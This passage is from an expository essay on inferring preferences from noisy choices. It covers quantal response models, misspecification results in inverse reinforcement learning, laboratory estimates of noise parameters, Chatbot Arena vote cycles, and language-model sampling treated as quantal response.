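With unlimited data, the test recovers every preference under any model with symmetric errors, including quantal response. It also works for drift-diffusion models, in which the agent accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. So a learner who believes the agent follows quantal response can use the test to rank two options without relying on that belief.

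If errors are symmetric, the learner can also use response times to rank payoff gaps. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time, and call the payoff gap Δ. By symmetry, the perceived gap is above 2Δ as often as it is below zero, which is 20% of the time. The choices made when it is above 2Δ are the person's fastest tea choices, and they make up a quarter of all tea choices (20/80). The slowest choice in this quarter therefore shows how long the person takes when the perceived gap is 2Δ. If the person chooses tea over juice 90% of the time, the corresponding time is that of the slowest choice in the fastest ninth (10/90). If this time is shorter than the one for coffee, the payoff gap between tea and juice is larger, so the person prefers coffee to juice, although the learner has never seen them choose between the two.

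Frequencies alone would support this conclusion only if the errors had the same distribution for both pairs. If they do, response times also let the learner predict exactly how often the person would choose coffee over juice.

### Quantal response equilibrium with unrestricted errors

In games, an analyst who can choose any distribution of errors can explain any behaviour, even if the payoffs are known. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 4 or 5. Yet it is a quantal response equilibrium for both players to cooperate 90% of the time if each overestimates the payoff from cooperating by 6 on 90% of occasions and underestimates it by 54 on the rest. These errors average zero, and they make cooperating look better than defecting 90% of the time.

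In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove that quantal response equilibrium (QRE) can fit any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game, even under strong restrictions on the errors. Researchers had often cited QRE's good fit to experimental data as evidence for it. Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit, as usually measured in these studies, is uninformative without assumptions about the error distribution. Logit QRE makes such an assumption, so some data can contradict it. For example, it never allows more than 50% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

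The result is a bigger problem for a learner who doesn't know the payoffs. If the observed play fits every payoff table, the feasible set contains every table, and the learner has gained no information about the payoffs.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey responded by restricting how choices depend on payoffs instead of specifying the errors. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005), they require four things:

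- Interiority: the player takes every action with some positive probability.
- Continuity: small changes in payoffs don't make the probabilities jump.
- Responsiveness: if the expected payoff of one action rises and the others stay the same, the player takes that action more often.
- Monotonicity: the player takes actions with higher expected payoffs more often than actions with lower ones.

Monotonicity rules out 90% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so experiments can now contradict the theory. It also lets the learner rank actions, since the more frequent of two actions must have the higher expected payoff against the opponent's actual play. But the four conditions don't determine how much more frequent a better action should be, so the sizes of the payoff differences remain unknown.

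The learner can also assume that the errors have the same distribution in several games. If the cost of cooperating rose to 7, an overestimate of 6 would no longer make cooperation look better, so players with the errors above would never cooperate. If they still cooperated half the time, the learner could reject that error distribution. No fixed distribution allows cooperation to become more common as its cost rises. This approach depends on the assumption that people err in the same way in different games, which may be wrong if some games are harder to understand.

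### Opposite payoffs behind the same behaviour

So far we have assumed that the agent always chooses whichever option looks best to it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption too. It describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The learner sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

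Suppose a woman drinks tea every morning, although she could have coffee. Here are three explanations:

- She likes tea and chooses what she likes.
- She hates tea and always chooses what she hates most.
- She has no preference and drinks tea out of habit.

Every reward function fits every possible behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are. Observing the woman in more situations helped with the hotel deposit, but it doesn't help here, because each explanation can be extended to fit everything she does.

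Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to a learner that wants to act on her behalf. Whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. The learner can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits her behaviour.

Choosing the simplest explanation would probably not give a realistic account of the woman's tastes and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that describes a planner and a reward function only has to apply the planner to the rewards to produce the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The habit explanation is about as simple as an explanation can be, because it takes only a few more instructions than a description of the behaviour.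 A realistic account would probably be more complex. Simplicity also does not rule out the opposite of that account, because a program can reverse both the rewards and the planner with two minus signs.

These arguments depend on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language and call their results semi-formal. Still, it is hard to see why two minus signs would make a program much longer in a natural programming language for describing behaviour.

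Response times don't solve the problem either. A person who always chose the option they liked less, and did so faster when the difference in liking was larger, would produce the same choices and response times as someone with opposite tastes who chose the option they liked more.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the rewards, which it can't derive from observation. People seem to share some of these, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. For the tea drinker, it is enough to assume monotonicity, which means that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and equally good options equally often. The learner can then infer that she likes tea.

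Alternatively, the learner can study behaviour in cases where the rewards are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a method that learns how behaviour relates to rewards from a dataset of demonstrations, then infers the rewards behind new ones. The method requires no theory of how people plan, but the new demonstrators must behave like those in the dataset.

### A construction in which a tiny error is disastrous

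Most learners have a noise model that is only approximately right, so they need to know how much a small error in it affects the payoffs they infer. Hong and colleagues measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(true probability / assumed probability) over the agent's choices, which is zero if the model is right. If an agent chooses A 70% of the time and the model predicts 63%, the divergence is about 0.01.

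There is a proven negative result for agents that choose from a continuous range of actions. However small the divergence allowed between the agent's behaviour and the learner's model, and whatever data the learner has, some agent meets that limit but has rewards far from the learner's estimate. The squared error is more than half of the largest possible squared distance between two candidate rewards.

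In their example, an agent picks a number from 0 to 1, and its reward depends on a hidden parameter θ, also between 0 and 1. Low numbers are best when θ is low, and high numbers are best when θ is high. The agent gives a quantal response, as the learner assumes, except that when θ is below 0.001, it gives numbers extremely close to 1 a billion times their usual weight. The learner sees the agent pick 1 and concludes that θ is close to 1, when it is close to 0.

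The two models can be almost identical because the special interval can be as narrow as we like. If it is a trillionth wide, the agent picks a number from it less than once in a thousand choices, even with the extra weight. The theorem requires the observed action to be the agent's most likely one, but in a continuous range this means only that the probability density is highest there, so nearly all the agent's choices would still fall elsewhere. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is adversarial, because it places the bias exactly where the observed action falls, and that such data may not be representative of the agent's behaviour.

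### When the error stays in proportion

Their positive result requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in the reward parameters. If we plot it against a parameter, it has to curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error of the learner's estimate is then at most

(2/c) × the KL divergence

where the divergence is an average over the situations that the agent actually encounters.

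The reason is easiest to see if we ignore sampling error. The learner chooses the parameters that give the observed choices the highest average log-probability under its model. At the true parameters this average is lower, but by no more than the KL divergence, because no model can give the choices a higher average log-probability than the true probabilities do. If the curvature is at least c and the true parameters are a distance d from the learned ones, the average is at least c·d²/2 lower at the true parameters. So c·d²/2 can't exceed the divergence.

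For a quantal response with two actions, this curvature is λ²p(1 − p), the Fisher information from earlier. The guarantee is therefore weakest where mistakes are rare. Suppose the payoff gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the divergence is 0.01. The bound then limits the typical error in the gap to about 0.22 if λ is 2, but only to 0.83 if λ is 7.6, which is almost no guarantee.

Concavity can also fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move if a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing the agent go up therefore supports two separate ranges, and a small change in the model could move the best estimate from one range to the other.

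They also bound the divergence for two specific biases, an incorrect belief about how actions work and an incorrect discount factor. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants can be very large for agents that look far ahead. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, the bound is 167, which is far too large to be useful.

The experiments were more encouraging than these bounds. In three 8-by-4 grids, the agent could stop at a nearby waypoint for a reward of 1 or take a more dangerous route to a goal worth 3. It slipped and moved in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The learner had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. It assumed the agent was noisily optimal, but the actual agents underestimated the chance of slipping or undervalued distant rewards. As the divergence between the assumed and actual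 agents increased, the error in the estimated reward grew less than proportionally.

The pattern was the same in the Lunar Lander game with simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly. Each dataset had 10,000 observations, and the learner chose among 32 possible landing pad positions. The test with ten human players, described earlier, gave similarly reassuring results.

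In all these experiments, the learner had only one number to find, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. There were no hidden deposits or other changes to the rewards that leave behaviour the same. Hong and colleagues set such ambiguities aside by assuming that the data determine a unique reward function.

### Which wrong models still give the right answer?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for these ambiguities and ask exactly which mistakes a learner can make without being misled. They consider a modest goal, finding a reward function with the same optimal plans as the true one, and a more ambitious goal, finding one that ranks all plans correctly, including plans that involve chance. The table shows when a learner with unlimited data is guaranteed to succeed.

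| Learner's assumption | Same optimal plans | Same ranking of all plans |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | If the agent takes every action sometimes, and the best ones most often | If the agent gives a quantal response, even with a different λ |
| Best response | Only if the assumption is right | Never |

A learner that assumes quantal response can find the best plan even if its noise model is almost entirely wrong, but it can misrank gambles. For example, suppose an agent's payoffs from A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, but its error rates depend only on rank, so that it chooses them 60%, 25% and 15% of the time. With λ = 1, the log-odds formula gives payoffs of 1.39, 0.51 and 0. The learner correctly concludes that A is best, but it also values a coin toss between A and C at 0.69, above B at 0.51. In fact, B is worth 2 and the coin toss 1.5. To compare a certain outcome with a gamble, the learner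 needs the relative sizes of the gaps between payoffs, and the wrong noise model distorts them.

A learner that assumes best response is fragile, even though it is meant to infer less from the behaviour. It treats every observed action as optimal, so a single mistake by the agent can mislead it. To get a reliable ranking, a learner should allow for errors, even if the exact error rates are in doubt.

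A quantal response learner can also fail if the agent is noisy in a different way. An agent that counts entropy as part of its payoff may choose a suboptimal action most often, because that action keeps more options open later.

The table applies when the learner knows the agent's discount factor γ and the effects of the agent's actions. Skalse and Abate prove that there is no guarantee for either goal if the learner is even slightly wrong about γ or those effects. For example, if the learner assumes that γ is 0.91 for the person who travels between home and a hotel, it can't rule out that they pay a deposit of 9,100 on arrival and get 10,000 back the next day, because the payment and refund would cancel out. But if the person's γ is really 0.9, the refund is worth only 9,000 to them on arrival, so the deposit would make every trip worse by 100. That error would be much larger than the real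 rewards if those are around 1 or 2.

Similarly, suppose someone walks on a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to land them directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward function gives 1 for all three places. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1, so we can't tell them apart from behaviour on this floor. On a dry floor, however, a step to the right gets 1 under the first and −1 under the second. A learner that wrongly assumes the floor is dry could therefore infer the opposite of what the person wants. This example is adapted from *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

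That work also measures how wrong the inferred rewards can be. The measure is 0 if two reward functions rank all plans the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. The work proves that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible if there is any error, however small, in γ or in the effects of actions. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect the next state, in which case γ doesn't matter.

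They show that small changes in the agent's behaviour can be even more damaging. If choice probabilities vary continuously with rewards, as they do under quantal response, no guarantee better than 1 is possible. For example, with λ = 1 and a reward gap of 0.01, the agent chooses the better action 50.25% of the time, so a change of half a percentage point would make the learner reverse the ranking. Excluding very small rewards doesn't prevent this, because a reward function can combine a large deposit, which doesn't affect behaviour, with very small real stakes.

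These results are less alarming than they seem, because a single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if the learner would do well with nearly all others. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible reward functions could remove such pairs, as long as the set still contains the true one. For example, it might be reasonable to exclude a deposit thousands of times larger than the other rewards. Their measure also ignores the overall scale of the rewards, so a reversed preference between two nearly equal options counts as a complete failure, even though acting on it would barely reduce the agent's reward.

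This also explains much of Skalse and Abate's disagreement with Hong and colleagues, who compare reward parameters directly and assume there is only one answer. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be far apart by that measure while ranking all plans identically, or very close while ranking them in opposite ways. They also call the concavity condition opaque. But a learner with one unknown number and a good idea of its range is in a situation closer to Hong and colleagues' experiments than to Skalse and Abate's worst case.

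How much it matters that the form of the noise is unknown or wrong depends on what the learner wants the rewards for. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner who only wants to imitate the agent doesn't need its true rewards, as long as the inferred ones help with the imitation.

A wrong λ is the least harmful error, because it only rescales the inferred payoffs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an agent whose λ differs from the assumed one as slightly suboptimal under the learner's model, and bounds the shortfall by a constant times (true λ / assumed λ − 1)². The squared term is 0.01 for a 10% error in λ and 0.04 for a 20% error. The bound applies only if the rescaled rewards stay within the range the learner considers possible.

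### Options the agent never considered

A noise model also includes a list of the options the agent is choosing from, and the learner may get this list wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because he doesn't notice a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes he saw both concludes that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Even the inferred ranking is wrong, and seeing him repeat the mistake would only make the robot more certain of it.

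They tested such errors in four 20-by-20 grids with lava, using randomly chosen lists of routes for the simulated person and the robot. The median loss was zero for every type of error, because the robot's beliefs often didn't change enough to affect its plan. The largest losses came when the best route was on the robot's list but not the person's, and the person's list also had routes that the robot's lacked. These losses were about ten times as large as the largest losses when only one of those conditions held.

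In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person instead demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot then formed very inaccurate beliefs about the rewards.

Some mistakes about the list cancel out on average. If the person would make the same choice from a short list as from a long one, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either list for the other, its expected loss is zero. Any harm from taking the short list for the long one is balanced by a benefit from the reverse mistake. The mistakes don't cancel if the robot always makes the same one, such as assuming that people notice everything on the shelf.

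### Rankings are safer than magnitudes

In the two-action case, the inferred sizes of payoff gaps depend more on the noise model than their ranking does. In the table below, the learner assumes quantal response with λ = 1. One agent makes normally distributed errors, with a spread chosen to match the error rates of quantal response when gaps are small. The other follows quantal response with λ = 1 but picks an action at random 2% of the time. The figures come from the log-odds formula and assume unlimited data.

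| True gap | Inferred gap, normal errors | Inferred gap, 2% random choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 5.09 | 3.56 |
| 6 | 9.37 | 4.38 |

The learner always identifies the better action and ranks the gaps correctly. But it overestimates the largest gap by more than half for one agent and underestimates it by more than a quarter for the other. Estimates of large gaps are the most sensitive to the assumed form of the noise because the learner infers these gaps from rare mistakes, and the two noise models differ most from quantal response in how often they produce such mistakes.

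Ranking two actions by payoff requires some assumption about the noise, because skewed errors or unnoticed options can reverse the ranking. Monotonicity, meaning that the agent chooses the better action more often, is enough, and many kinds of noise satisfy it. To infer the size of the payoff gap between two actions, the learner has to know the whole curve that links payoffs to error rates.

A ranking isn't always enough, though, as the examples of Knox and colleagues showed. A learner that needs the sizes of the gaps can fit more than one noise model to the same choices and see which conclusions change. For the agents in the table, estimated gaps of 1 and 2 would barely change, while an estimated gap of 6 would depend mostly on the model.

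## Do real errors have the form that the inference needs?

Experimenters set the payoffs in laboratory experiments, so they can test whether people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise and whether the same curve always relates the error rate to the stakes. These experiments give good evidence that errors respond to payoffs, but the curve seems to vary across games and people.

### Errors respond to payoffs

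Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, ran experiments to separate several models of noisy play. They found significant evidence that people choose partly at random but respond to payoffs, and that some people respond more than others.

*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) studies games in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. Adding quantal responses to a model in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason significantly improved the fit in every class of game. The combined model also fitted the pooled data better than quantal response equilibrium did, so noise was only part of the explanation.

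Both results rely on particular formulas for the noise. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2016) assumes only that errors have the same distribution in every game, so that in two-action games an action can't become less common when its payoff advantage grows. In a series of matching pennies games, in which one player wants the two actions to match and the other doesn't, pooled data from all the players contradicted the hypothesis, but individual data from more than half of them did not. Melo and colleagues suggest that people differ substantially from one another, though a single person's choices also provide a weaker test.

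### Where the laboratory estimates of λ come from

When the payoffs are known, λ is the only unknown in the quantal response formula. For each candidate λ, researchers calculate how often players in a quantal response equilibrium would take each action, then pick the value that makes the observed counts most likely. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted their model to several experiments in this way, and their paper is one of the three sources that Wu and colleagues cite for the range of 4 to 16.

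These numbers mean little without the payoff scale. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) reports that λ = 1.05 best fits a well-known set of two-player games, but that value is in the experiment's own payoff units, so we can't compare it directly with 7.6.

The estimates also depend on what the researchers count as a payoff. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) reports an experiment in which each player chose between a safe action that paid 160 or 200 cents and a risky one that paid 10 or 370. If people cared only about expected money, one of the two players would choose the risky action at least half the time in any quantal response equilibrium, whatever λ was. In the experiment, players in that role chose it only 35% of the time.

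Goeree and colleagues therefore let the payoff from x cents be x^(1−r), where r measures risk aversion, and estimated r and the noise together. They did the same for two earlier sets of matching pennies games. They report the noise as μ, which is 1/λ.

| Experiment | Risk aversion r | Noise μ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, paid in lottery tickets | 0.42 | 0.010 | 100 |
| Matching pennies, paid in money | 0.43 | 0.042 | 24 |
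| Safe and risky actions | 0.44 | 0.150 | 6.7 |

The risk aversion estimates are almost identical, while λ varies fifteenfold. Goeree and colleagues suspect that different payoff scales, subjects and procedures caused the variation. They tried to put the payoffs on a common scale, but how to do this for lottery tickets was unclear. The last estimate of μ is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.06. Still, a learner who had to borrow λ from one of these experiments could badly misjudge the payoffs. If someone chose an action 88% of the time, the learner would infer a payoff gap of 0.02 with λ = 100 and 0.30 with λ = 6.7.

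The stable values of r are encouraging because r describes the shape of people's payoffs. The people who played the game with safe and risky actions also chose between pairs of lotteries, and those choices gave an r of 0.31. This is somewhat lower than 0.44, but both estimates show moderate risk aversion. Researchers therefore recovered similar payoffs from two different tasks, at least for the average person, even though they had to re-estimate the noise each time.

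### Does λ stay the same across games?

Quantal response with a fixed λ predicts that people will choose more sharply if all their payoffs are scaled up by the same factor. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000), by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, found little support for this. In one comparison, the experimenters quadrupled one player's payoffs, and that player's most common action fell from about 63% of choices to about 59%.

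McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber fitted the data better by allowing λ to differ between people. Goeree and colleagues instead point to risk aversion, which makes large amounts of money count for less and can cancel the effect of higher stakes. If risk aversion is responsible, the noise model is right and a learner has to correct the payoffs, but if people differ in λ, it needs a different noise model.

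*The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) notes that estimates of λ can differ by a factor of ten across games. It proposes that some actions attract people because they stand out, and shows that a model with this feature can explain the differences with a roughly constant λ.

The largest test comes from Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people in 2,416 two-player, two-action games. Participants received no feedback between games, so the data show how people play a game that is new to them. Zhu and colleagues scored each model on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and a neural network trained on the same decisions gets 100%.

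| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Quantal response with one λ for all games, limited reasoning and risk aversion | 82% |
| λ and beliefs about the other player's λ vary by game | 96% |
| Depth of reasoning also varies by game | 97% |

A single λ therefore does quite well, but letting it vary closes most of the remaining gap. Zhu and colleagues found that people were noisier in more complex games, such as those that take more steps of reasoning or involve harder trade-offs between actions. They built an index of complexity from such features and tested it on 500 new games. In games with higher scores, people took longer and felt less sure that they had chosen well, though both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

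A learner could in principle use such an index to adjust λ for each game, but the index includes features of the payoffs, such as their scale and variance. A learner trying to find the payoffs would therefore have to estimate them and λ together, and a 60–40 split in choices could mean either a small payoff gap or a complicated game.

### Does it stay the same across people?

*Homogeneity Bias* points out that most experiments estimate a single λ from a pool of subjects, although we should expect people to differ. Pooling is a problem even if everyone follows the formula exactly. Suppose half the population has λ = 2 and the other half λ = 12. The table shows what a learner would see if it treated the population as one agent.

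| True payoff gap | Share choosing the better action | λ that fits this share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 94% | 2.8 |

No single λ fits all three rows, because nearly all the mistakes at large gaps come from the noisier half. If the learner estimated λ from the small gap and applied it to the largest one, it would infer a gap of 0.42 instead of 1.

### Close in value or hard to notice?

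Sensitivity can also differ between comparisons made by the same person. Xing models this with the equation

log-odds = η + β·Δ

where Δ is the payoff gap that the person would recognise after careful thought. β measures how much attention the difference gets, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the option on the left. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues have a similar default term, but here β can also differ from one comparison to the next.

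The equation is a simplified version of the costly-information model from the first section, with β equal to 1 divided by the cost of a unit of information. β is high for a spelling mistake, which is easy to notice, and low for a subtle flaw in a long argument.

Suppose people prefer one answer to another 52% of the time, and there is no default. The log-odds are then 0.08. If β = 1, the two answers are almost equally good, but if β = 0.04, the gap Δ is 2, which would produce an 88% majority if people paid full attention. Asking more people doesn't help, because their choices depend only on the product of β and Δ.

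When attention is low, a learner also needs more choices to rank the options. Xing proves that the number of choices needed to find out which option is better grows with 1/(β·Δ)². For the 52% split, a learner needs at least 500 choices to keep the chance of error below 5%. If attention fell to a tenth of its level, the learner would need at least 50,000.

### A test for whether any single score fits

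With three or more options, a learner can check whether sensitivity is uneven. If every option has a single score and the log-odds are the differences between scores, then the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. More generally, Xing states that a set of scores fits the choice frequencies exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

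The learned ranking can be wrong when errors don't have the form that the inference needs. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and there are no defaults. People easily notice the difference between B and C but pay little attention to the other differences. The numbers below use one of the noise levels for which Xing confirms the result.

| Comparison | True gap | Attention β | Log-odds | Share choosing the better option |
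|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right in every pair. But the log-odds around the cycle add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, not 0, so no set of scores fits exactly. If people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B gets the highest score because it beats C so heavily, even though most people prefer A to B.

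More votes in the same proportions would only make the learner more certain of the wrong ranking. The ranking also depends on how often people compare each pair. If they compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, A would come first.

A learner that counted majorities would have ranked these options correctly, but it couldn't have estimated the sizes of the gaps between them. For example, it couldn't have distinguished payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 from payoffs of 100, 1 and 0. Xing shows that, without defaults, any payoffs that agree with the majorities can explain the frequencies if β is free to vary.

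Passing the test doesn't show that the scores are payoffs either. If people habitually favour short answers, and each answer gets a fixed bonus that depends on its length, the log-odds still add up to zero around every cycle. The learner's scores then include the bonus.

### Votes on chatbots

Xing applied the test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two language models gave the better answer. The data contain 57,477 votes on 64 models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing kept 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models.

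About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Sampling error alone would produce some cyclic variation, but in simulations where each model had a true score, the cyclic share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only one simulation in 20. Xing therefore rejects the hypothesis that a single score per model explains the votes (p = 0.008).

The departure is small. The best scores lose only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, some of it due to sampling error, so a single score still predicts win rates well. The result also depends on how one treats ties. When Xing counted them as half a win for each model, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06 and disappeared when the analysis also included rarely compared pairs.

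Uneven attention is only one possible cause of the cycles. The votes come from many people asking many questions, and pooling them can produce cycles by itself. If some voters ask about code and others about poetry, for example, each group's votes could fit consistent scores even though the combined votes do not. Xing acknowledges this. The data are therefore evidence against a single score, but they don't show why it fails.

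### Response times and gaze

The choices between rotated bars, which Xing also analysed, give more direct evidence of uneven sensitivity, because the experimenters knew the true gaps. The log-odds of a correct choice rose by 1.14 per unit of the gap on average, but by anywhere from 0.45 to 2.70 for individuals. With a true gap of 2, the least sensitive person would choose correctly about 71% of the time and the most sensitive about 99.5%. A learner that used the average sensitivity for both would infer gaps of 0.8 and 4.7.

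Response times provided some of the missing information. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. One response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, while one choice carried almost none. This is a small amount, but every choice comes with a response time. The finding fits the theoretical result that response times can help a learner rank payoff gaps.

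Gaze seemed to act more like a default. For the same gap, each extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it. People may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it, so this doesn't prove that gaze influences choice. Judging angles also differs from having preferences. Response times could be less informative about preferences if people spend longer on decisions that matter more to them.

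### Choices against stated values

Another way to check a noise model is to measure the same payoffs by two methods. Experimenters can ask people to choose between a lottery and a sure amount of money, or to state the amount they would find as good as the lottery. Since the 1970s, researchers have found that people take the safe option more often in choices than their stated values imply. Some researchers have concluded that people have no stable preferences and form them only when asked.

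O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, object that stated values and choices can disagree even when preferences are stable, because one may be noisier than the other. Suppose a lottery is worth $16 to someone. Her stated values vary around $16 with a standard deviation of $4, while the threshold she applies in choices varies around $16 with a standard deviation of $8. If the sure amount is $20, her stated value is below it 84% of the time, but she chooses the sure amount only 69% of the time. If the sure amount is $12, the figures are 16% and 31%. Her choices therefore seem less cautious than her stated values at $20 and more cautious at $12, although the lottery is always worth the same to her.

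O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 earlier experiments, along with 424 from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and stated values. People favoured the safe option more often when choosing than when stating values in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the recent ones. The researchers then tested whether stable preferences with symmetric noise could explain these results. Even when they also assumed that preferences are distributed symmetrically and independently of the noise, they could reject stable preferences in only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones.

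The linked data allow a stronger test. O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted the recent experiments into 84 groups, each with one valuation task and several offers. Assuming that preferences and noise are normally distributed, they estimated the average value of the lottery separately from choices and from stated values. The two averages differed significantly in 65 of the 84 groups by one method and in 69 by another.

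Choices looked more cautious than stated values in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half. They tended to look more cautious when the alternative to a sure amount was a lottery with two outcomes, and less cautious when the lottery had three.

One stable payoff plus noise can therefore explain most of the overall percentages, but it does not easily explain how individuals' choices relate to their stated values. The assumption of normality may be part of the reason, since stated values were skewed, with a median $2.77 above the mean. Any of these tests can fail because an assumption about the noise is wrong, even when preferences are stable.

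Choices were about twice as variable as stated values, which suggests that asking for values gives a learner more precise data. This supports Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to ask people how much they would pay for a better chatbot answer. But a learner may infer different payoffs from a person's choices than from their stated values, and the data don't show which are right.

### Mistakes that repeat

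Quantal response also assumes that each mistake is independent of the last. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A learner with the correct goal, taking the shortest route, that treats errors as independent will still predict route B on the fifth day, while most of us would predict route A.

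Repeated mistakes can badly mislead a learner that is inferring payoffs. Suppose λ = 1 and route A is either better than route B by 1 or worse by 1. If the errors are independent, each trip by route A multiplies the odds that A is better by e, so four trips multiply them by about 55. But if the person picked a route once by quantal response and then stuck to it out of habit, the four trips reflect a single choice and multiply the odds by only 2.7. After a month of commuting by route A, a learner that assumes independence would assign a probability of almost 1 to A being better, even though it has no more evidence than on the first day.

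Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential formula to whole policies rather than single actions. A person follows a policy with probability proportional to exp(λ × its expected total reward). Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but a person who makes a mistake in some situation will probably repeat it when that situation recurs. The learner starts with this distribution and updates it as it observes the person's actions.

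The new model was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Each model was given the reward and had to predict each player's next move. In all three kitchens, the usual Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The new model did almost as well as one trained to imitate other human players, although it was given no human data before the game, which lasted less than three minutes.

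Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if a model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, a learner can't use that model to infer an unknown reward. This is too strong as a general rule, because a learner with a badly wrong noise model can sometimes still find the best plan. But their result is a serious concern for tasks in which people develop habits. Laidlaw and Dragan expected their own model to improve reward inference too, but left this for future work.

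Later researchers also adapted their models to individuals, but not all of these models account for habitual errors. Ghosal and colleagues estimated a separate λ for each person, which captures how often someone errs but not a tendency to repeat the same error. Jacob and colleagues' model of search depth can predict that a chess player will keep missing the same kind of move.

### Language models as the agents

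A learner can also try to infer payoffs from a language model's choices. These choices can follow the quantal response formula exactly because of how the model samples its output, regardless of its preferences. The model scores every candidate for the next word or part of a word, then picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature), where the temperature is set by the user or developer. If the model answers a question with a single letter, A or B, its choices follow the formula with λ = 1/temperature and with scores in place of payoffs.

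Halving the temperature doubles all the log-odds, just as doubling λ would, whatever the scores represent. The learner still has to find out whether the gap between two scores grows with the strength of a preference or with something else, such as how common a phrase is in the training data.

In other respects, language models are convenient to study. A learner with access to the scores can calculate the exact choice probabilities without waiting for rare mistakes. It can also repeat a question thousands of times without earlier answers affecting later ones. These advantages help with estimation but not with identification. If the model reasons at length before it answers, its final choice depends on many random steps, so its choice frequencies may not follow the formula.

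In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text. They then fitted a random-utility model in which each outcome's payoff follows a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. The separate variances let the model represent some comparisons as noisier than others, which Bradley–Terry can't. Larger language models gave more consistent answers, with fewer cycles in which they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the fitted payoffs predicted their choices better.

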